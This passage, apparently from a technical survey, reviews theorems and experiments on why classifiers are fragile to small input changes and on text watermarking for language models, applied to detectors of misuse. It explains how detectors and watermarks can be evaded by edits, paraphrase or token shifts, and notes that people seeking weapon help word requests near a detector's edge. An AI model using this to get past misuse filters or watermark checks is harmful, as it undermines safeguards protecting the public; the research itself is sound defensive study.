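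Any classifier of images then also divides up the space of random numbers, where the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions applies. If no label covers more than half of the images, more than 80% of them can be given a different label by a change of size at most 2L. The generator can also produce the changed image. After scaling, a typical image has size at least √(d − 1), so for fixed L the change becomes small relative to the image as d grows. It is at most about L/5 times the image's size for d = 100 and L/50 times for d = 10,000.

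Their general formula also covers rare labels. If a detector flags one image in 100,000, at least 99.3% of the flagged images lose the flag under a change of size L. For a label that covers half of the images, the figure is at least 68%. This agrees with the earlier result for bit strings, where rarer sets were also thinner.

Fawzi and colleagues count any change of label, whether or not it is a mistake, so their theorem supports claim (a) and applies even to a perfect classifier. They also prove that when two classifiers rarely disagree, many of the small input changes that alter one's label also alter the other's. One of the two could be a person's judgement, in which case many of the small changes that alter an accurate classifier's label also alter the true label.

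They conclude from this that if people's judgements withstand small changes, no smooth generator with very large d can produce the natural distribution of images.

Their experiments suggest that geometry explains only part of the fragility of real networks. For photographs of house numbers, the theory implies that changes of at most 36% of an image's size are enough to alter the label of a quarter of images. For the three networks they tested, changes of about 3% were enough when the result had to be an image from the generator, and 0.4% to 1.4% when any change was allowed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the theoretical figure was 10%, but even for a network trained to resist attacks, 0.8% was enough with the generator restriction and 0.2% without it.

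### Telling altered data from genuine data

A defender might try to detect that someone has tampered with the input, rather than detect the harmful behaviour itself. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that this could work on their spheres. Most of a classifier's ordinary mistakes there are also close to a correctly classified point, so nothing distinguishes them from the mistakes an attacker finds.

*Can We Spot a Fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) studies tampering with data. A genuine data point is a list of n independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution. An adversary looks at the point and must move it by at least a distance r, using changes from a fixed set. A tester then sees one point and has to say whether it is genuine or altered. The aim is to find how large r can be before the tester can reliably succeed.

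An adversary who may change every coordinate can move a genuine point a distance of about 2√n without being detected. Reversing the sign of every coordinate moves the point about that far, and the result has exactly the same distribution as genuine data, so no test can tell them apart. Moving the point much farther would make it suspiciously long, because genuine points have length close to √n.

Large alterations can remain hidden even if the adversary may change only a few coordinates. For n = 2,500, a genuine point has a length of about 50. If the adversary may change 25 coordinates, the theorem of Mendelson and colleagues implies that they can hide an alteration of length 24 so well that any test's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 95%, compared with 100% for random guessing.

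This result requires the set of permitted changes to be highly symmetric. If every permitted change has to shift the first coordinate substantially, the tester can just check that coordinate. Mendelson and colleagues suggested a more general formula, the *focused width*, which would account for such cases. It would give the right threshold, up to a constant factor, for any set that contains the opposite of each of its changes.

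Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved this conjecture with a counterexample in which the adversary must shift every coordinate by an odd multiple of a fixed step. The tester applies a cosine wave that changes sign with every such shift to each coordinate, then adds up the results. In high dimensions, the total is almost always positive for genuine data and negative after tampering. This test detects alterations smaller than the conjecture allowed, by a factor that grows with √(log n). An adversary with a rigid set of options can therefore be easier to catch than the geometry of those options suggests.

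These theorems concern only whether an alteration is noticeable. They don't require the altered point to have a harmful property or to evade a detector for one. The proof that tampering can go unnoticed also relies on reversing signs, which has no obvious counterpart for tokens.

### What the theorems assume

The results for arbitrary classifiers differ mainly in their assumptions about the data and in what they place near a typical input:

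| Result | Assumed inputs | What is nearby | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Gifford | All strings equally likely | A different label, for minority classes | Yes |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Random points on a sphere | A mistake | No |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Fair coin tosses | A mistake | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Independent positions, among others | A mistake or other undesired input | No, if the undesired inputs are mistakes |
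| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | A different label | Yes |

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, compare twelve results on image classifiers, none of which covers every classifier on every kind of data. Every result that covers arbitrary classifiers assumes that the attacked inputs come from some random distribution. The results that allow arbitrary inputs restrict the classifier, for example to linear rules or to networks with random weights.

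In some of the results they review, fragility depends on the size of the network. For certain distributions of data, every accurate network of a given size is unstable, but a larger network can be both accurate and stable. An attack that always works on one network may therefore succeed because of that network's design, even when the data allow a robust classifier.

Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, but consider the theory a plausible high-level explanation of why classifiers are fragile in practice. They also note that classifiers usually withstand random changes much better than deliberate ones, so a developer who tests a detector only with random noise can badly overestimate its robustness.

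## Whether real images and text meet the theorems' assumptions

The theorems apply to real images and text only if these are spread out in much the same way as coin tosses or random points on a sphere. Researchers have worked out how spread out a class of images must be for the argument to hold, and have measured how quickly sets of real images grow. They have studied text much less, and most of what we know about it counts against the assumption.

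### A condition on density

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) allows a class of images to have almost any distribution, as long as its density has a maximum. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U be the class's highest density in the cube, relative to a uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of the volume has U = 10.

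One of their theorems concerns changes to a limited number of values. It covers any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random image from the class, the probability is at least

1 − 2U·e^(−k²/n)

that the classifier either gets the image wrong already or can be made to by altering at most k values.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality to show that the points with depth greater than k fill at most a fraction 2e^(−k²/n) of the cube. The probability that a point from the class falls in this region is then at most U times that fraction.

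A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. If U were 1, altering 150 of them would be enough for more than 99.8% of images. But if the class uses only the middle half of each value's range, it fills 2^(−n) of the cube, so U is 2^n and the theorem gives no information until k exceeds 83% of the values. If the class uses only 37% (1/e) of each range, U is e^n and the theorem gives no information for any k. A second version, for Euclidean distance, still gives information at that density, but the changes it allows are about as large as the distance between two images of random static.

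Shafahi and colleagues also say that a classifier could avoid the problem by answering "don't know" to anything unfamiliar. The corresponding detector would flag everything except recognisably harmless text. That is more than half of all strings, so Dai and Gifford's theorem would no longer limit the depth of the flagged set. The unflagged strings would be the minority instead, so a few typing errors in a harmless message might get it flagged.

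### Larger images

Larger images need not make classifiers easier to fool, although people often assume they do because they have more dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the limit on the best possible classifier's robustness, measured in Euclidean distance, then grows by a factor of exactly b. The image's size by the same measure also grows by a factor of b, so the limit stays the same relative to the image. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but U grows just enough to cancel the effect.

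Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. But when the researchers included attacked images in the training data, the size of change a network could withstand doubled each time the image's width doubled, as the theorem implies for the best possible classifier. The ordinary networks' extra fragility therefore came from how they were trained.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but the networks for photographs were far easier to fool, whether or not they were trained on attacked images. The researchers suggested that the photographs are more spread out, which would lower the limit for every classifier. But they did not measure U directly, and a harder learning task could produce the same result.

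### Measuring how quickly sets of images grow

A more direct test is to look for a set of images that grows slowly when we add every image within the permitted change of its members. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for the set that grows least among those that contain at least a given share of images, such as 5%. If a classifier's mistakes formed exactly that set, its error under attack would be the lowest possible for a classifier with 5% ordinary error.

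Nobody can check every set, so they searched among simple ones. For attacks that can change every pixel slightly, they found dense clusters of similar images, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as mistakes. They counted how many new images lay within the permitted change of a mistake. They proved that the best set of this kind approaches the true optimum as the numbers of images and boxes grow together. With limited data, the result is an upper estimate of the unavoidable error, because another set may grow more slowly.

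On MNIST's handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to shift by up to 30% of its range, the estimated unavoidable error was 8.3%. A leading robust network of the time had an error of 10.7% under attack. On CIFAR-10's photographs, with shifts of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, the estimate was 29% and the network's error was 53%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the network's error on digits, but only about half of it on photographs.

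Even these estimates turned out to be much too high. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut through the space of images. They first tried the method on artificial data from a normal distribution, where the exact answer was 84.13%, and obtained 84.18%. The older method had not found any set that stayed below 100%. On real images, the new estimates were far lower:

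| Dataset | Permitted shift per pixel | Minimum ordinary error | Estimate by Mahloujifar and colleagues | Estimate by Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30% of the range | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30% of the range | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 of 255 levels | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| House numbers | 1% of the range | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |

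The error under attack can never be lower than the ordinary error, so an estimate of 6.3% means that concentration adds almost nothing to the ordinary error. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of fragility on these datasets. A detector's missed set is usually much rarer than 5% of inputs, which would make the limit even looser.

However, a slow-growing set may not resemble the mistakes a real classifier makes. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, note that the best half-space can consist of images far from any other class, which a trained classifier would easily get right. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people find ambiguous. Zhang and Evans therefore used labels from many people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to restrict the search to sets about as ambiguous as the best networks'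 mistakes.

For classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error, the restriction lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to about 82%. The best network of the time reached 66%, so ambiguous images explain part of the gap but leave about 16 percentage points unexplained. A network published in 2023 reached 71%, still about 11 points below the estimated limit.

### When a robust classifier must exist

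In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They proved that if a classifier is right about all but a share δ of images, even after any change of size ε, then at least one class has all but δ of its probability inside a volume proportional to e^(−nε), which is tiny when the dimension n is large.

Tight packing is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes could be packed into the same small region. Pal and colleagues added a condition that keeps the classes apart. Each class needs a region that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images can lie within 2ε of another class's region. A classifier can then assign each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region, except where these areas overlap. It misclassifies at most a share δ + γ of images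 under changes of size ε.

This condition applies to each class separately, so a rare class can meet it. Averaging robustness over all inputs would be misleading for a rare class. Pal and colleagues note that if 95% of images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust. By the same measure, a detector that never flags anything is also quite robust when the behaviour it should catch is rare.

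Pal and colleagues also constructed an example on a sphere where the density has no maximum, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no information. One class occupies a cap, the region within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point, and the other covers the rest of the sphere. If the first class were spread evenly over the cap in 500 dimensions, practically all of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge. They instead made every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, so only a tenth of the class is that close to the edge. A detector that flags the cap has the same flagged set in both cases, but whether most flagged inputs are close to the edge depends on how they are distributed within the cap.

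These results prove that a robust classifier exists for such data, but they don't prove that training will find it. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated in this way, because people classify them robustly.

### Exponential misalignment

If the data allow robust classifiers, something about present networks must make them fragile. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that networks assign far too many inputs to each concept. They studied what they call a network's *perceptual manifold* for a concept such as "cat", which is the set of all images that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence.

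To estimate the dimension of this set, they started from images of random static, adjusted each one until the network was confident, and measured how the resulting images varied. Their main measure, the *participation ratio*, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for real images.

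CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, gave similar results. The set of images it matched strongly to a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Samples from either set look like static to a person.

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently label exponentially many images that people would not. A set of images that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to almost any image. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512.

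The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have sets that are lower-dimensional and farther from random images. Both predictions held across 18 networks. The most robust networks' sets still had about 250 dimensions. But in these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, which had between 80 and 140 dimensions, some samples became recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

The two predictions are not fully independent, because a short distance would itself produce a high measured dimension, whatever the overall shape of the set. Random static varies equally in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the adjusted images will still vary in nearly every direction. The participation ratio also measures spread rather than volume. The experiments show that almost any static is close to an image that ordinary networks confidently label as a cat, but they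 don't show that high dimension is the cause.

On this account, present networks are fragile, but not every possible classifier has to be. Salvatore and colleagues argue that better training could reduce the dimension of a network's set, whereas the dimension of the image space is fixed. This fits the finding that concentration explains little of the fragility on CIFAR-10. They expect something similar in language models, where many gibberish strings probably lead to any given next token, but they tested only images.

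### Natural text as a share of all strings

We can estimate what fraction of possible token strings are natural text from how predictable English is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses language models to measure that predictability. One of the models has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so choosing a token at random takes 16.6 bits. Its tokens average 4.79 characters on web pages.

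With thousands of characters of context, they put the information in each new character at less than half a bit for some kinds of text. To be cautious, we can use 1 bit, the top of the range that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 from people's guesses. A token of natural text then carries about 4.8 bits, so there are roughly 2^(4.8n) plausible texts of n tokens, out of 2^(16.6n) possible strings. Their share is

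2^(−11.8n) ≈ e^(−8.2n).

The bound on the distance to a classifier's nearest mistake gives no information once the missed inputs have a total probability below e^(−2n), where n is the number of tokens. If every string is equally likely and a detector's misses are all natural text, their total probability is far below this limit. Natural text makes up about 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰ of all 2,500-token strings, while the limit at that length is about 10⁻²¹⁷¹. English would need to carry almost 2.9 bits per character for natural text to reach the limit.

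Shafahi and colleagues' condition also fails. We can apply their theorem to tokens by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 100,278 equal intervals, one for each token. A class that spreads evenly over natural text then has a density of about e^(8.2n), but the theorem for k changes becomes useless once the density reaches e^n.

A detector may also miss garbled versions of harmful requests, which could make the set of inputs it misses large enough for the bound to apply. But the bound would then imply only that most random strings are close to a missed string, which might itself be garbled.

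### Half English, half Chinese

We could instead measure rarity among the messages people send. The missed set's probability of one in two million is far above the e^(−2n) limit, but the bound also requires independent tokens. Without independence, large sets can lie far apart.

Suppose half of a service's messages are in English and half in Chinese, and each is 2,500 tokens long. Turning an English message into a Chinese one means replacing nearly every token. If tokens were independent, though, 99% of messages would be within about 105 token changes of any set that contains half of all messages.

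Suppose a detector flags every string in which at least half of the tokens are Chinese. A message written entirely in Chinese has depth 1,251. Dai and Gifford's theorem still holds, because most flagged strings are gibberish at the edge of the set. If a tenth of the vocabulary is Chinese, about 89% of flagged strings have exactly 1,250 Chinese tokens, the minimum for being flagged.

If only one message in 100,000 were Chinese, the messages the detector flagged would be rare but just as deep. So rarity in real traffic does not by itself make a flagged set shallow. Language is an unusually favourable case, though, because almost every token is evidence of it, whereas whether a message asks for help with a weapon may depend on a handful of words.

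### Sequences whose parts depend on each other

*Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method* (Kontorovich and Ramanan, 2008) proves a bound for sequences whose parts may depend on each other. The bound weakens as the dependence grows. Suppose two texts are identical before position i and have different tokens at i. For each later position j, let η be the largest possible difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two distributions of everything from j onwards. D is the largest value, over all i, of 1 plus the sum of η over the later positions.

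As before, let f be the number of changes needed to turn a text into a missed one. Kontorovich and Ramanan's theorem implies that f differs from its average by t or more with probability at most

2e^(−t²/(2nD²)).

If the tokens are independent, D is 1. If each token depends only on the one before it, and this influence shrinks by at least 10% at every step, D is at most 10.

For 2,500 tokens and a missed set with a probability of one in a million, this bound puts 99% of texts within about 432 × D changes of a miss. Even when D is 1, that is about twice the 207 changes given by the theorem for independent tokens, because the general theorem has a weaker constant. Once D exceeds about 5.8, the distance is longer than the text, so the bound gives no information. In the two-language example, the first word usually indicates the language of everything that follows, so D is close to 2,500.

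Text in a single language also has long-range dependence. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested how well four language models could predict passages of about 131,000 tokens from books and scientific papers. Each doubling of the preceding text improved the predictions at every length they measured, though each gain was roughly a fifth smaller than the last.

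This is evidence that influence doesn't fade quickly enough to keep D small. It isn't conclusive, because Lufkin and colleagues measured average improvements in prediction, while D depends on the worst case. If D is large, missed texts may still be near, but the theorems no longer guarantee it.

Measuring concentration directly, as researchers have done for images, could help settle the matter. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, describes several ways to estimate a dataset's robustness limit from its concentration. No one appears to have published such a measurement for text, using either Hamming or edit distance. Finding one slow-growing set of texts would not be enough, because a real detector's misses might form a very different set, as they did for photographs.

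## Watermarks, a rare property that survives edits

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider plants in the model's output so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, according to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026). Text from any other source should almost never match the pattern, so the set of texts the detector flags has to be tiny. Some watermarks nevertheless survive changes to a large share of the words, so rarity alone does not make a detector easy to evade.

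### A key of 1,000 bits

Suppose the secret key is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the detector flags any 1,000-bit string that matches the key in at least 600 places. A string written without the key matches in about 500 places and has about a 1.4 in 10¹⁰ chance of reaching 600.

This figure doesn't depend on how people write, because a randomly drawn key makes each position in any string a fair coin toss. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, note that a random key lets a designer limit the false positive rate without any assumption about human text. "Rare" here means that few of the possible keys would make a given string show the watermark by chance.

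The flagged set contains every string within 400 flips of the key. It is a Hamming ball, so no set of the same size is thicker, but it is still very thin. About 34% of its members agree with the key in exactly 600 places, so one flip can remove them from the set. Ten or fewer flips can remove about 99%.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 bits and considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each. The provider plants a watermark by making the generator copy the key's bit half the time and toss a fair coin otherwise. The result agrees with the key in about 750 places. Someone who knows the key must flip 151 bits to get such a string out of the flagged set. Someone who doesn't know it has to flip about 300, because a quarter of the flips create an agreement instead of breaking one.

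Only about one flagged string in 10²⁷ agrees with the key in 700 or more places, but practically everything this generator writes does. Nearly all flagged strings are within ten flips of the edge, but nearly all the flagged strings anyone will ever see are more than 100 flips away. A theorem about the average flagged string therefore need not describe the strings a detector is run on. To describe those, we have to know who or what produces them.

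### When one insertion shifts everything

In the toy watermark, two edits are enough to remove the flag from a string with a depth of 151 in Hamming distance. Inserting a bit at the start and deleting the last one shifts every bit by one place, which lowers the agreement with the key to about 500.

It also works only once, because two texts made with the same key would agree in about 625 places instead of 500, and anyone who compared them could see that something was hidden. A practical watermark has to cope with insertions, deletions and repeated use, and with text in which some words are far more likely than others.

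### A watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as the key. In one version of the scheme, the generator shuffles the vocabulary and lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each token a segment as long as its probability. It then writes the token whose segment contains the next number in the key.

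Each token still has exactly the probability the model assigned it when averaged over random keys, which is what "distortion-free" means. But the text is correlated with the key, because a small number in the key tends to select a token from early in the shuffled vocabulary. The detector can test for this correlation without the model or the prompt. It also compares the text with fresh random keys, and if the true key matches better than all of 99 others, the p-value is 0.01.

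The detector handles insertions and deletions by sliding blocks of text along the key and finding the best match, allowing gaps but penalising them. One well-preserved block can be enough to detect the watermark, even inside a longer text that someone else wrote. The generator starts at a random point in the key so that it doesn't give the same answer every time.

How well this works depends on how predictable the text is. Kuditipudi and colleagues define the *watermark potential* α as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the model has only one possible answer, α is 0 and there is no choice in which to hide a signal. For an unedited text of m tokens and a key of n numbers, the probability that an unrelated key matches as well as the true one is at most about

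2n · e^(−mα²/288)

when the vocabulary is large. If someone replaces half of the tokens, α roughly halves. Because α is squared, the detector then needs about four times as much text. There is no fixed share of substitutions at which the guarantee stops, as long as enough unpredictable tokens remain. For insertions and deletions the guarantee is weaker, since allowing gaps also gives unrelated text many more ways to match. It fails once the share of edits exceeds roughly 1/log k, where k is the length of the blocks that the detector compares.

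The proven bound is very loose. With a key of 10,000 numbers, it guarantees a probability below 1% only for texts of more than about 4,200 tokens, even if α is close to 1. In experiments with the language models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the more powerful of the two watermark versions reached a p-value of 0.01 from 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of them.

Results were much worse for Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, because its answers were more predictable. Its responses had a median length of around 100 tokens, and only about 25% of them were detectable at the same level. The limiting factor was how much choice the model had. A rarer flagged set would not have made these responses any shallower.

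### Codes that look random

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues can produce repeated answers. The starting point in the key determines the whole answer to a given prompt, so a key of 10,000 numbers allows at most 10,000 different answers to that prompt, and the first repeat is likely after around 100. They wanted a stronger property, *undetectability*, which means that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many answers it collects.

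Their scheme relies on a *pseudorandom code*, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. A pseudorandom code does the same, but its codewords look like random strings to anyone without the key. The encoder produces a new codeword each time, so comparing codewords reveals nothing useful without the key.

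Golowich and Moitra start with a binary code that tolerates substitutions. Each codeword contains many short random strings, each followed by an extra bit. The extra bit is a secret function of a few bits of the string, with some deliberate noise added, and a secret shuffle hides which bits belong together. The decoder undoes the shuffle and counts how many extra bits agree with the function. About half agree in an unrelated string, but noticeably more than half agree in a codeword, even after many flips, because each extra bit depends on so few others.

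To handle insertions and deletions, the construction switches to a large alphabet in which each symbol stands for a position in the binary codeword. A position is 1 if any of its symbols appears in the text and 0 otherwise. The order of the symbols no longer matters, so an insertion doesn't shift the rest of the codeword. Inserting or deleting a symbol changes at most one bit of the codeword, and substituting one changes at most two.

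The last step hides the code in a language model's output. A secret function assigns each of the model's tokens to a code symbol. The generator then picks each token to match the next code symbol whenever it can do so without changing the model's probabilities. When the next token is nearly certain, the generator usually can't do this, so the codeword has an error before anyone edits the text.

The guarantee therefore depends on the text's *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. The *entropy rate* is the average entropy per token as a share of the maximum possible for the vocabulary. For any constant α, if a text is long enough and its entropy rate is somewhat above 6α, the detector finds the watermark with near certainty even after edits to a share of the text up to cα², where c is a fixed constant. This holds even if the editor chooses the edits deliberately, as long as they don't have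 the key. The detector has a negligible probability of flagging any fixed text that the generator did not write.

This proves that a flagged set can be extremely rare and still contain text that stays flagged after edits to a constant fraction of its tokens. But the theorem requires the share of edits to be below α²/24, so even for completely unpredictable text, the proof covers at most one edit in about 860 tokens. At that setting, a code with blocks of 1,000 symbols would need a vocabulary of about 10⁵⁶ tokens, whereas real vocabularies have around 10⁵. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single "mega-tokens". Groups of 12 would be large enough, but changing one word would then alter a whole group.

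The proof also assumes that certain simple functions look random to every efficient program. This assumption holds if some well-studied learning problems are hard.

### Smaller vocabularies and stronger editors

Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, removed the need for an enormous vocabulary. They describe realistic text as having only about one bit of entropy per word, and their watermark works at any constant entropy per token. It tolerates a share of edits at least proportional to the seventh power of that entropy, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the entropy cuts the guaranteed share to less than a hundredth.

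Their scheme also withstands an editor who has the key and unlimited computing power. In the earlier constructions, unflagged text might exist within the permitted number of edits, but an editor without the key could not find it. Those constructions rule out claim (c), that an adversary can find an unflagged input within that number of edits. The new scheme also rules out claim (a), that such an input exists, for nearly all the text that the generator writes.

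The new scheme's undetectability relies on the *permuted codes conjecture*. The conjecture is that no efficient program can distinguish random strings from codewords of a suitable error-correcting code that have gone through three steps: replacing some symbols at random, shuffling the positions, and secretly renaming the symbols at each position. Christ and colleagues showed that the conjecture would be false in general if any one of these steps were left out.

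*Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026) tested the conjecture for permuted Reed–Solomon codes. Its method distinguishes codewords from random strings but needs more samples than the conjecture allows, so it does not refute the conjecture. An older family of codes proved weaker. Wang and colleagues, whose earlier work the paper describes, detected a watermark based on those codes without the key in about four million operations. Strong security would require texts far longer than current models write.

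Other constructions accept weaker robustness to gain other properties. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first binary code that tolerates edits and lets anyone create codewords but only the key-holder decode them. The code uses a random mapping that, with constant probability, turns k edits into at most about k² substitutions. The number of edits it tolerates grows more slowly than the length of the text, so the share of the text that can be edited shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

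In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) designed a watermark for text in which only a constant share of the tokens has at least one bit of entropy. It survives replacing almost half the tokens, but only if the replacements fall at random.

| Scheme | What it survives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Many substitutions, or a slowly shrinking share of edits | Unpredictable text |
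| Golowich and Moitra | A constant share of edits by someone without the key | A constant entropy rate and a huge vocabulary |
| Christ and colleagues | A constant share of edits, even by someone with the key | Constant entropy per token and a new conjecture |
| Huang and colleagues | A shrinking share of edits | Standard assumptions about decoding noisy equations |
| Mazor and colleagues | Random replacement of almost half of the tokens | One bit of entropy in a constant share of tokens |

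### How much editing any watermark can survive

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no watermark can survive the corruption of more than a share 1 − 1/q of its symbols, where q is the size of the alphabet. To see why, suppose someone replaces every symbol with a random one. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so on average a share 1 − 1/q of the text changes. The result is a random string with no connection to the key. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag random strings in general, so its false positive rate would be too high to be useful.

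For bits, the limit is a corruption rate of one half. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at any lower rate, so the limit is exact. The limit matters in practice for at least one image watermark, because a routine operation that left pictures looking the same flipped about half of the hidden bits and reliably erased the mark.

For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives a limit above 99.999%, which is hardly a restriction. The limit is much lower for predictable text, as Mazor and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a model writes a long list in which each entry is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most half of the entries, an editor can reach at least half of all possible lists. Either the detector fails to flag one of these lists, or it flags a random list at least half of the time. So the number of plausible choices at each step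 is a more useful measure than the size of the vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues considered an editor who may change as much as they like, provided the quality doesn't suffer. A *strong* watermark, by their definition, is one that no efficient editor can remove without making the text worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The editor can judge how good a text is as an answer to the prompt.
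- The editor can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes lead to an almost random good answer.

An almost random good answer has practically no connection with the key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags innocent text. Rarity matters here because a low false positive rate means the detector flags only a small minority of good answers, leaving plenty of unflagged ones to reach.

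The final text need not resemble the original or even have the same meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, another essay that would get the same grade is good enough. So the result doesn't conflict with Golowich and Moitra's guarantees, which cover only a limited number of edits.

The assumption about changes is the harder of the two to assess. It fails if a question has only one good answer, but then a watermark is impossible too. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking itself relies on having many good answers to choose from. The assumption is more doubtful, though, when those answers fall into separate groups that small changes cannot connect. In tests, Zhang's team removed three existing watermarks from the output of the language model Llama2-7B with little loss of quality, according to GPT-4.

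Golowich and Moitra accept that a determined adversary can always train a model without a watermark. They designed their scheme to survive edits by honest editors who want to improve a text and by lazy ones, such as a student with an essay due in an hour.

### Watermarks in practice in 2026

Newer evaluations also find that watermarks withstand moderate editing much better than thorough rewriting. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which proposes a watermark that carries a message, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most watermarks based on word choice. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several schemes with 32-bit messages. The share of bits recovered correctly fell sharply once edits affected more than 10% of the words, and was close to chance after paraphrasing. Recovering a message is harder than detecting that a watermark is present, so these figures don't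 apply directly to simpler schemes.

*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) calculates how quickly random substitutions weaken a common type of watermark, in which the few preceding tokens help determine each token choice. If the detector needs the four previous tokens to check each token, as SynthID-Text's generally does, a single substitution can spoil five checks. Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves about 59% of the checks intact.

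The detector can't separate the spoiled checks from the surviving ones, so the spoiled checks dilute the rest. The length of text it needs grows with the inverse square of the surviving share, so it needs 2.9 times as much text at 10% substitutions and 9.3 times as much at 20%. These losses are substantial but gradual, whereas one substitution would remove about a third of all the flagged strings in the toy example.

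Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable as far as is technically feasible. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for its signatories to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, text of about that length could be too short for a definite verdict after ordinary editing. They propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases. They also warn that unflagged text may still come from the model, since someone may have removed the watermark.

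### Nobody plants a signal in misuse

A watermark's generator is designed to work with its detector. It can push every text far past the detection threshold before anyone edits it, and its designers can calculate how far. Watermarked text therefore lies much deeper inside the flagged set than the average flagged string. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, however, the person writing the message wants to avoid detection, and so has every reason to choose wording near the edge of the flagged set or outside it. The flagged messages that people actually send might then lie closer to the edge than the average flagged string.

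Misuse detection also has no counterpart to the random key, which guarantees a low false positive rate for any text. Developers have to measure a trained classifier's false positive rate, and it can change when the traffic does. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the same difference between watermarks and detectors that look for machine-written text without a planted signal. The reported error rates of those detectors come from limited datasets and rarely fall below one in a thousand. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of this kind because of low accuracy.

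Without a planted signal, a detector of machine-written text also faces a statistical limit. Let d be the *total variation distance* between human and machine text, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. Delbianco and colleagues cite a proof that no detector can have an AUROC above

1/2 + d − d²/2.

If d is 0.2, the limit is 0.68, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. As models write more like people, d shrinks.

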